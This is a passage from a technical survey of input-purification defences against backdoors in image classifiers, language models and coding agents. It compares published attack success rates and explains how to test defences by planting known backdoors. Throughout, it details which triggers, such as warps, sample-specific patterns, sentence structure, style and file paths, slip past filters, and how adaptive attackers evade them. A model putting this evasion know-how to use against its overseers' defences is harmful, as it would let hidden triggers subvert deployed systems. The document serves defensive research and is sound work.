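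WaNet, an attack that Abbasi and colleagues describe, warps the whole picture too slightly for people to notice. It adds no pattern that a filter could smooth away, and moving the picture by a few pixels moves the warp with it. A further random distortion might disguise the warp, but neither Li and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested this in their experiments.

Qiu and colleagues compared 71 transformations on three backdoored models. The triggers were invisible noise, a small optimised pattern in the corner, and a watermark across pictures of faces. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by clean accuracy, both measured on only 200 images.

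| Treatment | Invisible noise | Corner pattern | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% / 90.0% | 99.0% / 89.5% | 100% / 96.0% |
| Flip | 96.5% / 90.0% | 97.5% / 89.0% | 38.5% / 93.0% |
| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 73.5% / 85.5% | 98.5% / 85.0% | 99.5% / 96.0% |
| Brighten, then median filter | 68.0% / 79.0% | 28.5% / 81.5% | 82.0% / 94.0% |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 64.5% / 80.5% | 25.0% / 84.0% | 87.0% / 74.0% |
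| Six transformations together | 42.0% / 61.0% | 13.5% / 64.5% | 36.0% / 40.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then three transformations | 18.0% / 81.0% | 8.0% / 82.5% | 1.0% / 91.0% |

These results are much less favourable to flipping and padding than Li and colleagues'. Both groups found that these transformations work against plain squares on CIFAR-10, where Qiu and colleagues measured an ASR of 9% after flipping and 7.5% after shrinking and padding. Their results differ for triggers optimised to influence a network. Flipping cut the ASR of Li and colleagues' trigger, which spread over the whole image, to 0.7% on ResNet-34, whereas Qiu and colleagues' invisible noise still had an ASR of 96.5% after flipping. The triggers were not identical, and the models may also have been trained with different augmentation, which would affect how well they recognise a mirrored trigger. A defender therefore cannot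 assume that the more favourable figure applies to their own model.

There is less evidence about JPEG. Qiu and colleagues' collection included SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression, but they did not choose it as one of the six transformations selected for keeping accuracy above 70% with the lowest ASR. This is only weak evidence against JPEG, because they also left out flipping, even though its average ASR of 77.5% in the table would have ranked it fifth.

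### Teaching the model the transformation first

Applying all six transformations together weakened every trigger but badly reduced the models' accuracy, which fell from 96% to 40% on the faces. To deal with this, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for five passes on 10,000 clean images altered by the six transformations. At inference, they used only three of the six: two median filters and a random combination of shifting, rotation and scaling. Across eight attacks, the average ASR fell from 95.4% to 5.3%, and average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%. With flipping alone, ASR averaged 41.7% and clean accuracy 82.8%. With shrinking and padding, they averaged 50.2% and 83.7%.

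Fine-tuning helps because it exposes the model to distorted pictures without exposing it to distorted triggers. Training on the suspect data with the same distortions would expose it to both. The method therefore requires clean images from a source the attacker could not reach, and 10,000 such images is a lot for many projects.

Neither half of the method was reliable alone. Fine-tuning without any transformation at inference eliminated the watermark backdoor on the face images, but a coloured square on the same images still had an attack success rate of 100%.

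The averages depend on a few small tests, and the paper probably contains a copying error. It gives the attack success rate of a watermark on CIFAR-10 after the defence as 18% in one table and 4.5% in another. The average of 5.3% is consistent with 4.5%, and 18% is also the result for invisible noise.

Qiu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, which they argue would be difficult because the attacker cannot predict the random choices in the transformations. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, since their attacker only needed to train the trigger over the whole range of shifts, without predicting the exact one. Training a trigger to survive two median filters as well might be harder, but randomness alone gives little protection. The randomness also gives an attacker who can resubmit the same image a new chance each time, which matters when testing the defence.

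### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short internal description and rebuilds the image from it. If trained on clean images, it learns to encode what they usually contain, so an odd patch tends to come out blurred or missing. Fine detail in the real picture tends to be blurred or lost too.

In Li and colleagues' tests on ResNet-34 and VGG-19, the autoencoder cut the attack success rate to between 1.7% and 2.7% for all three attacks, including the symmetrical trigger that flipping could not disrupt. Clean accuracy fell by 4.7 to 6.6 percentage points. Against the optimised pattern spread over the whole image, the attack success rate was 4.5% on ResNet-34 and 11.6% on VGG-19.

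The autoencoder took about 2,000 seconds to train on a 2016 graphics card. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the backdoor out of the model, took about 80,000 seconds on ResNet-34. Li and colleagues did not report how long the autoencoder takes to process one image, but a single pass through a small network should be quick.

An autoencoder trained on the suspect data might learn to reproduce the trigger. With 500 stamped images among 50,000, the white square is rare but always identical, so leaving it out would produce a small, regular error that training could remove. The trainer should therefore use images from a separate source and check by eye what the autoencoder does to a few test patches.

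### Masking and inpainting

Blurring a whole image to remove a small patch loses a lot of detail. Masking covers only the suspicious area, and inpainting fills it with plausible content. Februus, a 2019 method by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, uses a heat map to find the part of the image that contributed most to the model's answer, removes it, and fills the gap using a generative network.

*TRIM*, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (2026), divides an image into regions, redraws the ones that look suspicious, and checks whether the model's answer changes. It then repairs all the confirmed regions together. It stores descriptions of the regions it has processed to save time on later images. TRIM needs no clean images, training data or access to the model's internals, only the ability to send inputs to the model and read its answers. But each region it checks adds to the number of queries,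 which matters if the model is slow or its owner charges per query.

Covering a region can change the model's answer even if the region contains no trigger. Covering the white square in a stamped picture of a frog changes the answer from "aeroplane" to "frog", but covering the frog in an ordinary picture also changes the answer. A method that mistakes the frog for a trigger will repaint the object that the model is supposed to recognise.

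Sample-specific triggers get around many of these checks. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) reports an attack success rate of 99.32% with them on CIFAR-10 and 94.65% accuracy on clean images. A trigger made for one image usually failed on another, and the model correctly labelled 88.16% of images with mismatched triggers. Nguyen and Tran point out that defences such as Februus confirm a suspected trigger by pasting it into clean images, where these triggers would usually appear harmless. They also found no visible trace of the trigger in heat maps of the model's attention.

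Nguyen and Tran report that the backdoor also survived smoothing and a reduction in the number of colours. This is plausible, since the model had learned to react to many different patterns, and a slightly blurred one may be close enough to the others. But they controlled the whole training process and trained the pattern generator together with the model. Someone who can only slip poisoned files into a dataset could not do that, so the attack is more dangerous for people who download finished models than for those who train their own.

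Triggers that are meaningful objects pose a different problem for any method that removes things from images. Qiu and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used a particular pair of glasses, green cars and cars with racing stripes as triggers, and they exclude such triggers from their defence. A purifier that removed all glasses from photographs of faces would stop the glasses trigger, but it would also alter the pictures of everyone who wears them. If it preserved glasses, the trigger would remain. Better training data, such as correctly labelled pictures of many people wearing similar glasses, is a more suitable remedy.

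### Diffusion purification

*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ZIP, a method that first blurs the image to break up the trigger. Blurring alone reduced the ASR but also clean accuracy, so ZIP then uses a pretrained diffusion model to restore the missing detail, with the blurred image as a guide. A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. ZIP needs no access to the classifier's internals and no examples of the trigger.

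Whether the repair removes a trigger depends on how much of the trigger remains in the blurred guide. Suppose the blur replaces each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average. A faint checkerboard that adds 10 to half of the pixels in each block and subtracts 10 from the rest averages out to zero, so the diffusion model has no trace of it to restore. A white square of 24 by 24 pixels that fills 36 whole blocks is unchanged by the averaging, so a faithful restoration will include it.

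A later test of ZIP showed this weakness on a different kind of model. *BadToken* (2025) planted a backdoor in LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. In one example, the trigger made LLaVA describe two dogs as two cats. ZIP weakened the attack somewhat but did not stop it, because the restored images kept much of the trigger, especially when it was a patch. ZIP had reportedly outperformed earlier defences on several datasets, but those tests covered other attacks, and the designers of the BadToken attack had no reason to tune ZIP carefully. Even so, visible patches are among the oldest triggers, and a purifier that leaves them recognisable is not enough protection on its own.

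Diffusion is also the slowest of these options, because the model runs many times for each image. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) says that ZIP needs a comparatively large amount of computation at inference. The paper's own method corrects the classifier's internal representation of an image rather than the image itself, so it requires access to the classifier's internals.

Most of the newest purifiers try to be faster, more thorough or gentler on the picture:

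- *BDFirewall* (2025) criticises earlier purifiers as slow and incomplete. It works in stages, matched to how visible different kinds of trigger are.
- *Lite-BD* (2026) goes back to cheap image transformations, arranged in two stages, and claims to need less computing than other defences that work without access to the model.
- *ODPure* (2026) is for object detectors, which report where each object is as well as what it is. A purifier for a detector has to keep every object in place, so shifting or repainting the picture is riskier than with a classifier.
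- Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, guide a text-to-image generator with a description of the picture's content, including tags for the objects in it. They report that this reliably removes backdoors from classifiers, CLIP-type models and image generators while preserving meaning.

These claims come from the methods' developers, and ZIP's record is a reason to wait for independent tests. Yu and colleagues' approach may also fail when the tags name the trigger. If sunglasses are the trigger and a photograph's tags include "sunglasses", a generator that follows the tags will paint them back in.

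### Triggers that never appeared in training

The defences so far try to alter a trigger so that it no longer matches the one in the training data. In *Lilith*, a July preprint, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can respond to triggers that already differ from the training trigger before any preprocessing. They poisoned each training set with a single faint pattern, then at inference used a family of related patterns that had not appeared in training. They chose these patterns using their own network and dataset, without access to the victim's.

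On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, as in the running example, the original pattern had an ASR of 99.5% and the new patterns averaged 97.1%. With 0.5% poisoned, the new patterns still averaged at least 90.0% in each of 25 combinations of dataset and network.

However, the backdoor responded only to certain patterns. Patterns chosen at random from the same restricted family had an ASR of 75.0%. When Feng and colleagues kept only those that their own network represented much like the original, the rate rose to 93.5%. Patterns from outside the family reached 10.1%, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

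Feng and colleagues explain this with the distances between a network's internal representations. Images with the original trigger form a cluster, and at its centre the attacker's class has a higher score than any other class, by a margin γ. Suppose no class's score can change by more than L per unit of distance from the centre. The attacker's class can then lose at most L per unit while its closest rival gains at most L, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L. A new pattern is therefore certain to work if the images containing it lie within a distance ρ of the centre that satisfies

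ρ < γ / (2L)

With a margin of 8 and L equal to 1, for example, any image less than 4 units from the centre gets the attacker's label. Two patterns can look quite different and both be within that distance.

The same reasoning helps explain why image transformations can fail. A blurred or shifted trigger is, in effect, another variant, and it stops working only if the change moves the image's representation out of the zone. Feng and colleagues report that the ASR stayed high after flipping, noise, JPEG compression, resizing, partial covering, and changes to brightness and contrast. Defences that purify the input generally left a higher ASR than those that change the model's internal features, but changing the features tended to reduce clean accuracy more. Heat maps showed the model's attention falling on different places for different patterns, which would make it hard for a method like Februus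 to find one region to remove.

The attack leaves some signs. Accuracy on clean images was between 0.3 and 5.3 percentage points lower than in a clean model, depending on the dataset, network and poison rate. On average, the most heavily altered pixel in an image changed by about 27 on a scale of 0 to 255, which may be noticeable in a plain area such as sky. The main lesson for a defender is that blocking the pattern found in a poisoned file, or confirming that a purifier removes it, does not show that the model is safe from other triggers in the same family.

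### Choosing a transformation

Random shrinking and padding is a reasonable first step for most photographs. It reduced clean accuracy by 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points in Li and colleagues' tests and adds almost no delay. Fine-tuning the model on transformed copies of trusted images made the largest difference in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, so it is also worth adding when a trainer has enough of those images. An autoencoder or a diffusion model is a better choice when an error would have serious consequences and a delay is acceptable. These steps don't replace filtering the training data, because the backdoor stays in the model and a single trigger that gets through can activate it.

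The table shows how well each step works against each kind of trigger. "Measured" marks results from the experiments described above, and "inferred" marks conclusions drawn from how the step works. "Untested" marks combinations that none of these experiments covered, though other researchers may have tested them.

| Trigger | Flip | Shrink and pad | Blur or JPEG | Autoencoder | Mask and inpaint | Diffusion |
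|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed place | Measured: mixed results | Measured: mixed results | Measured: weakened | Measured: mostly stopped | Inferred: stopped if found | Measured: often survives |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | Measured: mixed results | Measured: mixed results | Measured: mostly survives | Measured: mostly stopped | Inferred: survives | Measured: weakened |
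| Patch trained with flips and shifts | Measured: survives | Measured: survives | Untested | Untested | Inferred: stopped if found | Untested |
| Physical object | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives | Untested | Inferred: stopped if found | Untested |
| Slight warping | Untested | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives | Untested | Inferred: survives | Untested |
| Low-frequency pattern | Untested | Untested | Inferred: survives | Untested | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives |
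| Sample-specific pattern | Untested | Untested | Measured: survives smoothing | Untested | Inferred: survives | Untested |
| Meaningful object | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives | Inferred: survives | Inferred: stopped only by removing real content | Inferred: survives |
| Lilith's unseen patterns | Measured: survives | Measured: survives resizing | Measured: survives JPEG | Untested | Inferred: survives | Measured: often survives purification |

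## Cleaning text inputs before the model reads them

Even the smallest edit to a text can change its meaning, whereas a photograph shifted two pixels to the left still shows the same thing. Deleting "not" from "do not delete the backups" reverses the instruction, and changing one character in a file path makes it point to a different file or to none. Because text consists of separate symbols, it cannot be blurred slightly to weaken every feature a little while keeping the whole recognisable.

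The defender also has to decide which text to clean. A film-review classifier reads one review at a time, but a coding agent reads prompts, files and tool outputs. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in such agents, notes that a trigger can arrive in any of these. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is in the model's own earlier answers, so a filter that cleans only the user's latest message would miss it.

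The main ways to clean a text input are to standardise its characters with Unicode normalisation, delete unlikely words, or paraphrase it. Text can be paraphrased by translating it into another language and back, which is called back-translation.

### Unicode normalisation

Unicode gives every character a number, and some characters that look alike have different numbers. An attacker can hide a trigger from readers by swapping a Latin "a" for the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, or by putting an invisible space inside a word. Normalisation converts equivalent ways of writing a character into one. The mildest common form, NFC, merges an "e" and a separate accent into the single character "é". A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as extra-wide letters with the ordinary ones.

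Neither form changes the Cyrillic letter or removes a zero-width space. Catching those requires a list of look-alikes and a list of invisible characters, and applying either one can damage legitimate text. For example, Persian spelling and many emoji depend on invisible joining characters. NFKC also turns 10² into 102.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in their agents with a rare-string trigger of ten half-width full stops, which are East Asian punctuation marks. NFC normalisation leaves these marks unchanged, while NFKC replaces each with the full-width version. The replacement might stop the backdoor, but it would need testing, because Souly and colleagues' model sometimes responded to phrases that only resembled its trigger. Deleting long runs of out-of-place symbols would be more direct. Normalisation does not change a trigger written in plain English letters.

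### Deleting the words that do not fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a sentence less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, using the language model GPT-2, and give each word a score:

f_i = p_0 − p_i

Here p_0 is the perplexity of the whole sentence and p_i is its perplexity without word i. The filter deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the lowest value that did not hurt accuracy on normal texts.

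For example, the trigger in the review "The gamelan score is cf quietly lovely" is "cf". The perplexities below, including p_0 = 400, are invented.

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 430 | −30 |
| gamelan | 250 | 150 |
| score | 450 | −50 |
| is | 420 | −20 |
| cf | 120 | 280 |
| quietly | 380 | 20 |
| lovely | 440 | −40 |

With a threshold of 100, the filter deletes "cf" and also "gamelan", the name of an Indonesian percussion orchestra, because GPT-2 assigns the word a low probability in a film review. The remaining text, "The score is quietly lovely", is still favourable, so a sentiment classifier labels it correctly, but an assistant asked which instruments the composer used could not answer correctly. Raising the threshold to 200 would keep "gamelan", but it would also keep any trigger that was only slightly unusual in its context.

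Qi and colleagues tested ONION on several classifiers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after filtering for BERT, a small language model that developers often fine-tune to classify text.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 38.1% | 100% → 52.7% | 100% → 52.3% |
| Words of medium frequency | 100% → 32.9% | 100% → 22.5% | 100% → 13.5% |
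| Common words | 93.3% → 38.6% | 98.9% → 23.3% | 100% → 13.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 75.6% | 100% → 58.7% | 100% → 36.6% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points in these tests, but an ASR of 38% or 52% still leaves a working backdoor. The word triggers were one word in each film review, three in each tweet and five in each news text, so a filter that caught most of them could still miss one. A common word left in the text is probably less effective as a trigger than a rare one, because the model has also learned from clean examples that contain the common word.

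For the rare word in film reviews, Qi and colleagues counted what happened to each of 912 triggered texts. ONION missed the trigger in 222, and the attack succeeded in all of them. It removed the trigger from the other 690, and 18.1% of those still got the attacker's label:

(222 × 100% + 690 × 18.1%) / 912 ≈ 38%

Some of that 18.1% must be ordinary mistakes, since the model also misclassified about 9% of clean reviews. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from triggers the filter misses.

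ONION deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, mostly rare ones, and 71% of the reviews lost none. Qi and colleagues concluded that these deletions hardly matter. By their counts, the model correctly classified about 82% of the reviews that lost a word and at least 90% of the rest, but reviews with unusual words may simply be harder to classify. Their conclusion is probably right for sentiment, but ONION can give many more false alarms on other data. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) used ONION to filter question-and-answer training examples and found that it flagged every example with a trigger word, but also 58.7% of the clean ones.

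Long texts are also a problem because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so one strange word raises it less when there are more words. Suppose ordinary words have a loss of 4 each and a trigger adds 10 to the total. In a sentence of 10 words, the trigger raises the average to 5 and the perplexity from 55 to 148. In a review of 250 words, it raises the average to 4.04 and the perplexity only to 57. The trigger's score, which is the increase in perplexity it causes, falls from about 94 to about 2, well below a threshold chosen for short sentences.

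This may be why *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found ONION useless on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. In the same paper's tests, ONION took an average of 1.52 seconds per text, because it runs GPT-2 again for every word. Scoring each sentence separately should help with both problems, though an agent that reads whole files would still have to wait a long time.

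Fixed sentences used as triggers get past ONION more often because no single word in them has a high score. Deleting any one word from "I watched this 3D movie", for example, leaves four that still fit together.

### Sentence structure as a trigger

ONION relies on the attacker inserting something. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) instead used sentence structure as the trigger. They rewrote whole sentences so that each poisoned example opened with a subordinate clause and every word belonged. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

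Three ways of cleaning the input were tested: ONION, back-translation through Chinese with Google's translator, and a paraphrasing network that forces every sentence into a plain subject-and-verb structure. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews with BERT, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model without a backdoor.

| Treatment | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Clean accuracy |
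|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| ONION | 40.3% | 81.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Back-translation | 49.9% | 53.8% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Forced plain structure | 58.3% | 66.4% | 62.0% | 82.0% |

ONION had no visible effect on the structural trigger. *BadLingual* (2025) reports similar results for a multilingual version of BERT, where ONION lowered the ASR of a syntactic attack from 99.8% to 97.0% on one dataset and from 92.5% to 88.8% on another.

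Back-translation did little better, probably because a translator follows the original clause by clause. A sentence that begins with "when" can usually be translated into Chinese with the condition still first, and it keeps that structure when translated back into English. Forcing a different structure worked better because it directly changed the trigger, but the defender has to know that the trigger is a sentence structure. It also lowered the clean model's accuracy by ten percentage points, and Qi, Li and colleagues call both methods impractical for this reason. Current language models should paraphrase with less damage than the tools of 2021, but we can't tell from these figures how much less.

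The attack needed a lot of poisoned data, 20% of the training set in these tests. It worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure that was rare in the clean data. The attack success rate was 96.9% with a structure that made up 0.01% of training sentences and 88.9% with one that made up 32%. Correctly labelled clean examples of the trigger structure therefore seem to weaken the backdoor, but only modestly.

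### Style and meaning

Writing style is another trigger that needs no suspicious word. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* uses a style-transfer model to rewrite sentences in a style that activates the backdoor. Paraphrasing should disrupt such a trigger if the paraphraser writes in a neutral style. But some attackers use the style of a particular language model as the trigger, and a defender who paraphrased with that model would add the trigger to every clean input. Both predictions about paraphrasing are inferences from how the attacks work.

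Paraphrasing an input, like rewriting training text, changes its form but keeps its content. The sentence about the suffering child could become "Watching a child suffer is no pleasure", which removes the opening clause and so the structural trigger. But if the trigger is a reference to Reykjavik, any accurate paraphrase will keep it.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers of both kinds. Some agents react to the user's city or to a range of internet addresses, which a paraphrase has to preserve. Others react to the language of the request or to a formal tone. Translating every request into plain English would probably remove these last two triggers, but the agent would no longer know which language the user wanted the answer in. *Kerkoporta* mentions an earlier attack triggered by the length of the input, for example anything over 100 tokens. This trigger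 has no particular word to delete, and a paraphrase stops it only if the paraphrase is short enough.

Paraphrasing can also help detect triggers. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a method that translates the input into German and back, then checks whether the model's response changes. The user can still get the answer to the original text, so paraphrasing errors do less harm, but the model has to respond twice. The method assumes that paraphrasing removes the trigger, so it would miss a trigger carried by the text's meaning, which would produce the same bad response both times.

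### Tests on instruction-tuned models

The BERT experiments used small classifiers that choose between a few labels. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested ONION on larger models that follow open-ended instructions. They poisoned 20% of the 52,000 training examples to make the models either rude or unwilling to answer when the trigger was present. They gave the models 218 test instructions, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the ASR before and after ONION.

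| Trigger | Llama2-7B, rude | Qwen3-8B, rude | Llama2-7B, refuses | Qwen3-8B, refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% → 29.4% | 48.6% → 33.5% | 87.6% → 45.0% | 42.2% → 60.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% → 80.6% | 82.1% → 77.7% | 86.7% → 85.8% | 85.8% → 93.6% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% → 86.6% | 87.6% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 88.5% | 88.5% → 85.8% |
| Style of GPT-4o | 83.5% → 53.7% | 60.6% → 31.8% | 87.0% → 82.6% | 35.8% → 55.0% |

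ONION still helps in most cases when the trigger is a rare word, but it does little when the trigger is a fixed sentence or a sentence structure, much as it did with BERT. The attack success rate rose in four of the 16 cases, all involving refusal. Deleting words may have left some instructions incomplete, so that the model refused them for that reason rather than because of the trigger.

The structural trigger can damage the instruction it is applied to. Kim and Lee's example asks for the average speed of a car, but the version with the trigger no longer contains a question. A Llama2 model without any backdoor refused 33.0% of instructions with the structural trigger, compared with 3.2% of those with the rare word, so the backdoor does not account for all of the 87.2% in the table.

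The style trigger was also less hidden than the others, because anyone who tested the backdoored Llama2 on ordinary instructions would have noticed a drop in accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 57.8% without a backdoor and 16.5% after training to refuse requests written in GPT-4o's style, which suggests that it often treated normal requests as triggered ones.

Kim and Lee had much more success by retraining the model. They added four triggers of their own to the training data, each paired with a nonsense reply, so that the model treated their triggers and the attacker's alike. They then used 128 clean examples to train it to ignore their own triggers. The ASR was below 4% in all 16 cases, although clean accuracy for Qwen3-8B fell by up to 5.5 percentage points in the rudeness tests. The method is sensitive to its settings. On a smaller Qwen3 model, using six added triggers instead of four left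 the ASR between 38.5% and 97.2%. The method also requires the ability to retrain the model.

In other recent tests, ONION's success also depended on the trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a paper on emotional style as a trigger, reports how often several attacks on text-classifying language models succeeded after filtering. One attack's success rate fell to between 1.6% and 50.2%, depending on the model and dataset, while the rates for three others stayed at 97.8% or higher.

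Back-translation has done no better on large models. *ICLShield* (2025) tested attacks that put poisoned examples in the prompt rather than the training data. ONION lowered the ASR by an average of only 3.47% and back-translation by 3.06%, while adding clean examples to the prompt lowered it by 29.14%. *The Model Plants the Trigger* found that neither ONION nor back-translation had much effect when the trigger was in the model's own earlier answers. The ASR for Mistral and Gemma models stayed at or near 100% in almost every setting. Because the model writes the trigger as part of a natural reply, a perplexity filter has no unusual text to detect.

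### Code and exact strings

Coding agents leave even less room for edits. According to *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), a trigger in code can be as small as the letters "_rb" in a variable name. It can also be dead code, which has no effect on the program's result, or an unusual but equivalent way of writing a common construction. In every case the program works as before, so running it doesn't reveal the trigger.

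*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) adapted ONION to source code by replacing GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same design but was trained on code. Deleting an odd token may be acceptable when the model only has to label a program as defective or sound, but an agent has to edit and run the program, and one missing bracket or name would break it.

A tool that parses the programming language could make safer changes, such as renaming local variables consistently, removing dead code and converting equivalent constructions to a single form. These changes should disrupt all three kinds of trigger, but that is an inference from how the triggers work. The tool would have to leave alone any name that other files use, so an attacker could put the trigger in one of those names. The agent's edits to the cleaned code would also have to be transferred back to the developer's original code.

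### Ordinary strings

The hardest case for input cleaning is an ordinary string used as a trigger, such as the file path containing a company's name that Hu and colleagues tested. They write that nobody can remove such paths from the input without making the agent less useful. No one seems to have directly tested input cleaning against this kind of trigger in an agent. In the closest experiment, Kim and Lee used a meaningful trigger that can occur naturally in users' prompts. They report the same overall trend as in their main tests, where their retraining method did far better than ONION, but their models answered instructions and did not work with files.

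We can therefore only infer the likely effect on a file path. Unicode normalisation would not change a path written in plain letters, so the trigger would remain. If a genuine file name contained unusual characters, normalisation could change the name so that the agent no longer finds the file. ONION might well delete the path, since paths are improbable as English prose. This would stop the backdoor but also make the request impossible to carry out. A careful paraphraser would copy the path exactly, but any mistake in copying it would send the agent to the wrong place.

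Substituting neutral names is more promising. A program between the user and the agent could replace each folder name with a label such as "folder7" and restore the real name just before a command runs. It would have to do this in every file listing, error message and document that the agent reads, because one missed name could activate the backdoor. The agent would also lose any useful information the names contained. The studies above did not test this either.

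Some ordinary facts do not need to be in the input. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* have a fixed system prompt that gives the user's name, location and internet address. An agent that only edits code rarely needs any of these, so leaving them out would remove several possible triggers without rewriting anything. An agent that handles travel needs the location, so that possible trigger would remain.

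For strings that the task requires, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent can do by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions, allowing only listed commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Whatever the trigger, their backdoored agent has to issue a command that downloads and runs a script, so a check on commands can stop it without recognising the trigger.

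## Testing the defence before relying on it

Results for the same defence have often differed widely between papers, so trainers need to test it on their own data and model. But nobody can measure the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, point out that this also stops defenders from tuning a defence to lower the ASR. Trainers can get round both problems by planting their own backdoors and measuring how well the defence removes them.

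### Planting known backdoors

The planted files should be added where outside data enters the pipeline, before extraction, filtering and resizing. For example, stamping a trigger on images that are already 32 by 32 pixels would not test the scaler.

For an image classifier, a reasonable set of triggers is a small patch with a false label, a faint pattern over the whole picture, a clean-label patch, a pattern that differs from picture to picture, and a patch hidden by an image-scaling attack. For a language model, the set could be a rare string, a whole sentence, a file path and a date. The trainer should plant each trigger at two or more poison counts, because heavy poisoning can be easier to remove. *BackdoorBench* gives an example using the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* method, which sets aside the examples that a model learns fastest and uses them to train the backdoor out. All 500 examples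 that the method set aside were poisoned when a clean-label attack poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, but none were when it poisoned 5%.

The trainer then needs four kinds of training run:

| Training data | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal accuracy, and the errors that the trigger causes without a backdoor | What the defence costs in accuracy |
| Poisoned | Whether the backdoor works at all | What remains of the backdoor |

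Without the bottom-left cell, a trainer could credit the defence with stopping an attack that never worked. Abad, Krček and colleagues encountered this problem in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences (a different paper from the 2023 *SoK* on triggers). Two of their attacks had a low ASR on handwritten digits even with no defence, so a detector that judged those models clean had not really failed.

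Training is partly random, so each cell needs several runs with different seeds. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a patch attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. If a defence fails in 20% of training runs, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all miss the failure (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance that ten will.

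The number of runs grows quickly. Five triggers at two poison counts make ten poisoned datasets, and the clean one makes eleven. Training on each with and without the defence, with five seeds, takes 110 runs. Testing three steps of the defence separately as well as together raises the total to 275. This is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model, whose trainer might have to use fewer triggers or a smaller model. A smaller model is an imperfect substitute because studies have found conflicting effects of model size on backdoors.

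Most of these runs should use the poisoned examples mixed with the clean data intended for the final model, because the mixture can produce a backdoor that the poisoned examples alone do not. When several suppliers provide fine-tuning data, a run on the poisoned examples alone shows whether checking the data from their supplier separately would have revealed the backdoor.

A trainer who uses the planted backdoors to set a filter's thresholds should reserve some of the triggers for the final test. Otherwise the test measures how well the filter catches the triggers it was tuned on, and the filter will probably do worse on an attacker's triggers.

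### Letting the attacker adapt

The backdoors planted so far come from an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. For an adaptive test, the trainer gives the code and settings to someone who did not build the pipeline, and sets a deadline and a fixed number of poisoned examples. That person looks for poison that passes the filters and a trigger that survives the transformations. The trainer then repeats the best attack with new seeds, because the best of many attempts may have succeeded partly by luck.

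A defence that seems to work can fail when tested against an attacker who has prepared for it. Shrinking and padding the inputs cut the success rate of Li and colleagues' clean-label attack to below 5%, but the rate was above 90% once the attacker had trained the trigger with the same random changes.

Testers should also vary the trigger at inference, because a test that uses only the exact trigger from the training data may underestimate the danger. In *BackdoorBench*'s CIFAR-10 tests, a patch that the model had learned in the top left corner also worked in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. Blended triggers tended to have a higher ASR when they were stronger at inference.

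Testers should run simple attacks as well as adaptive ones. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that the plain BadNets patch still had an average ASR of 93.8% when a clustering defence was applied before training. If an adaptive attack fails, the tester may simply have needed more time or a better idea, so the test report should include how long they spent and what they tried.

### When a low ASR misleads

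Suppose the tester tries 300 triggered inputs and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If an attack never succeeds in 300 inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 inputs without a success. The inputs also have to be independent, so ten answers to each of 30 prompts provide much less evidence than one answer to each of 300.

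A low rate per try matters more when the model meets the trigger repeatedly. With a 4% chance on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent tries is

1 − 0.96³² ≈ 0.73

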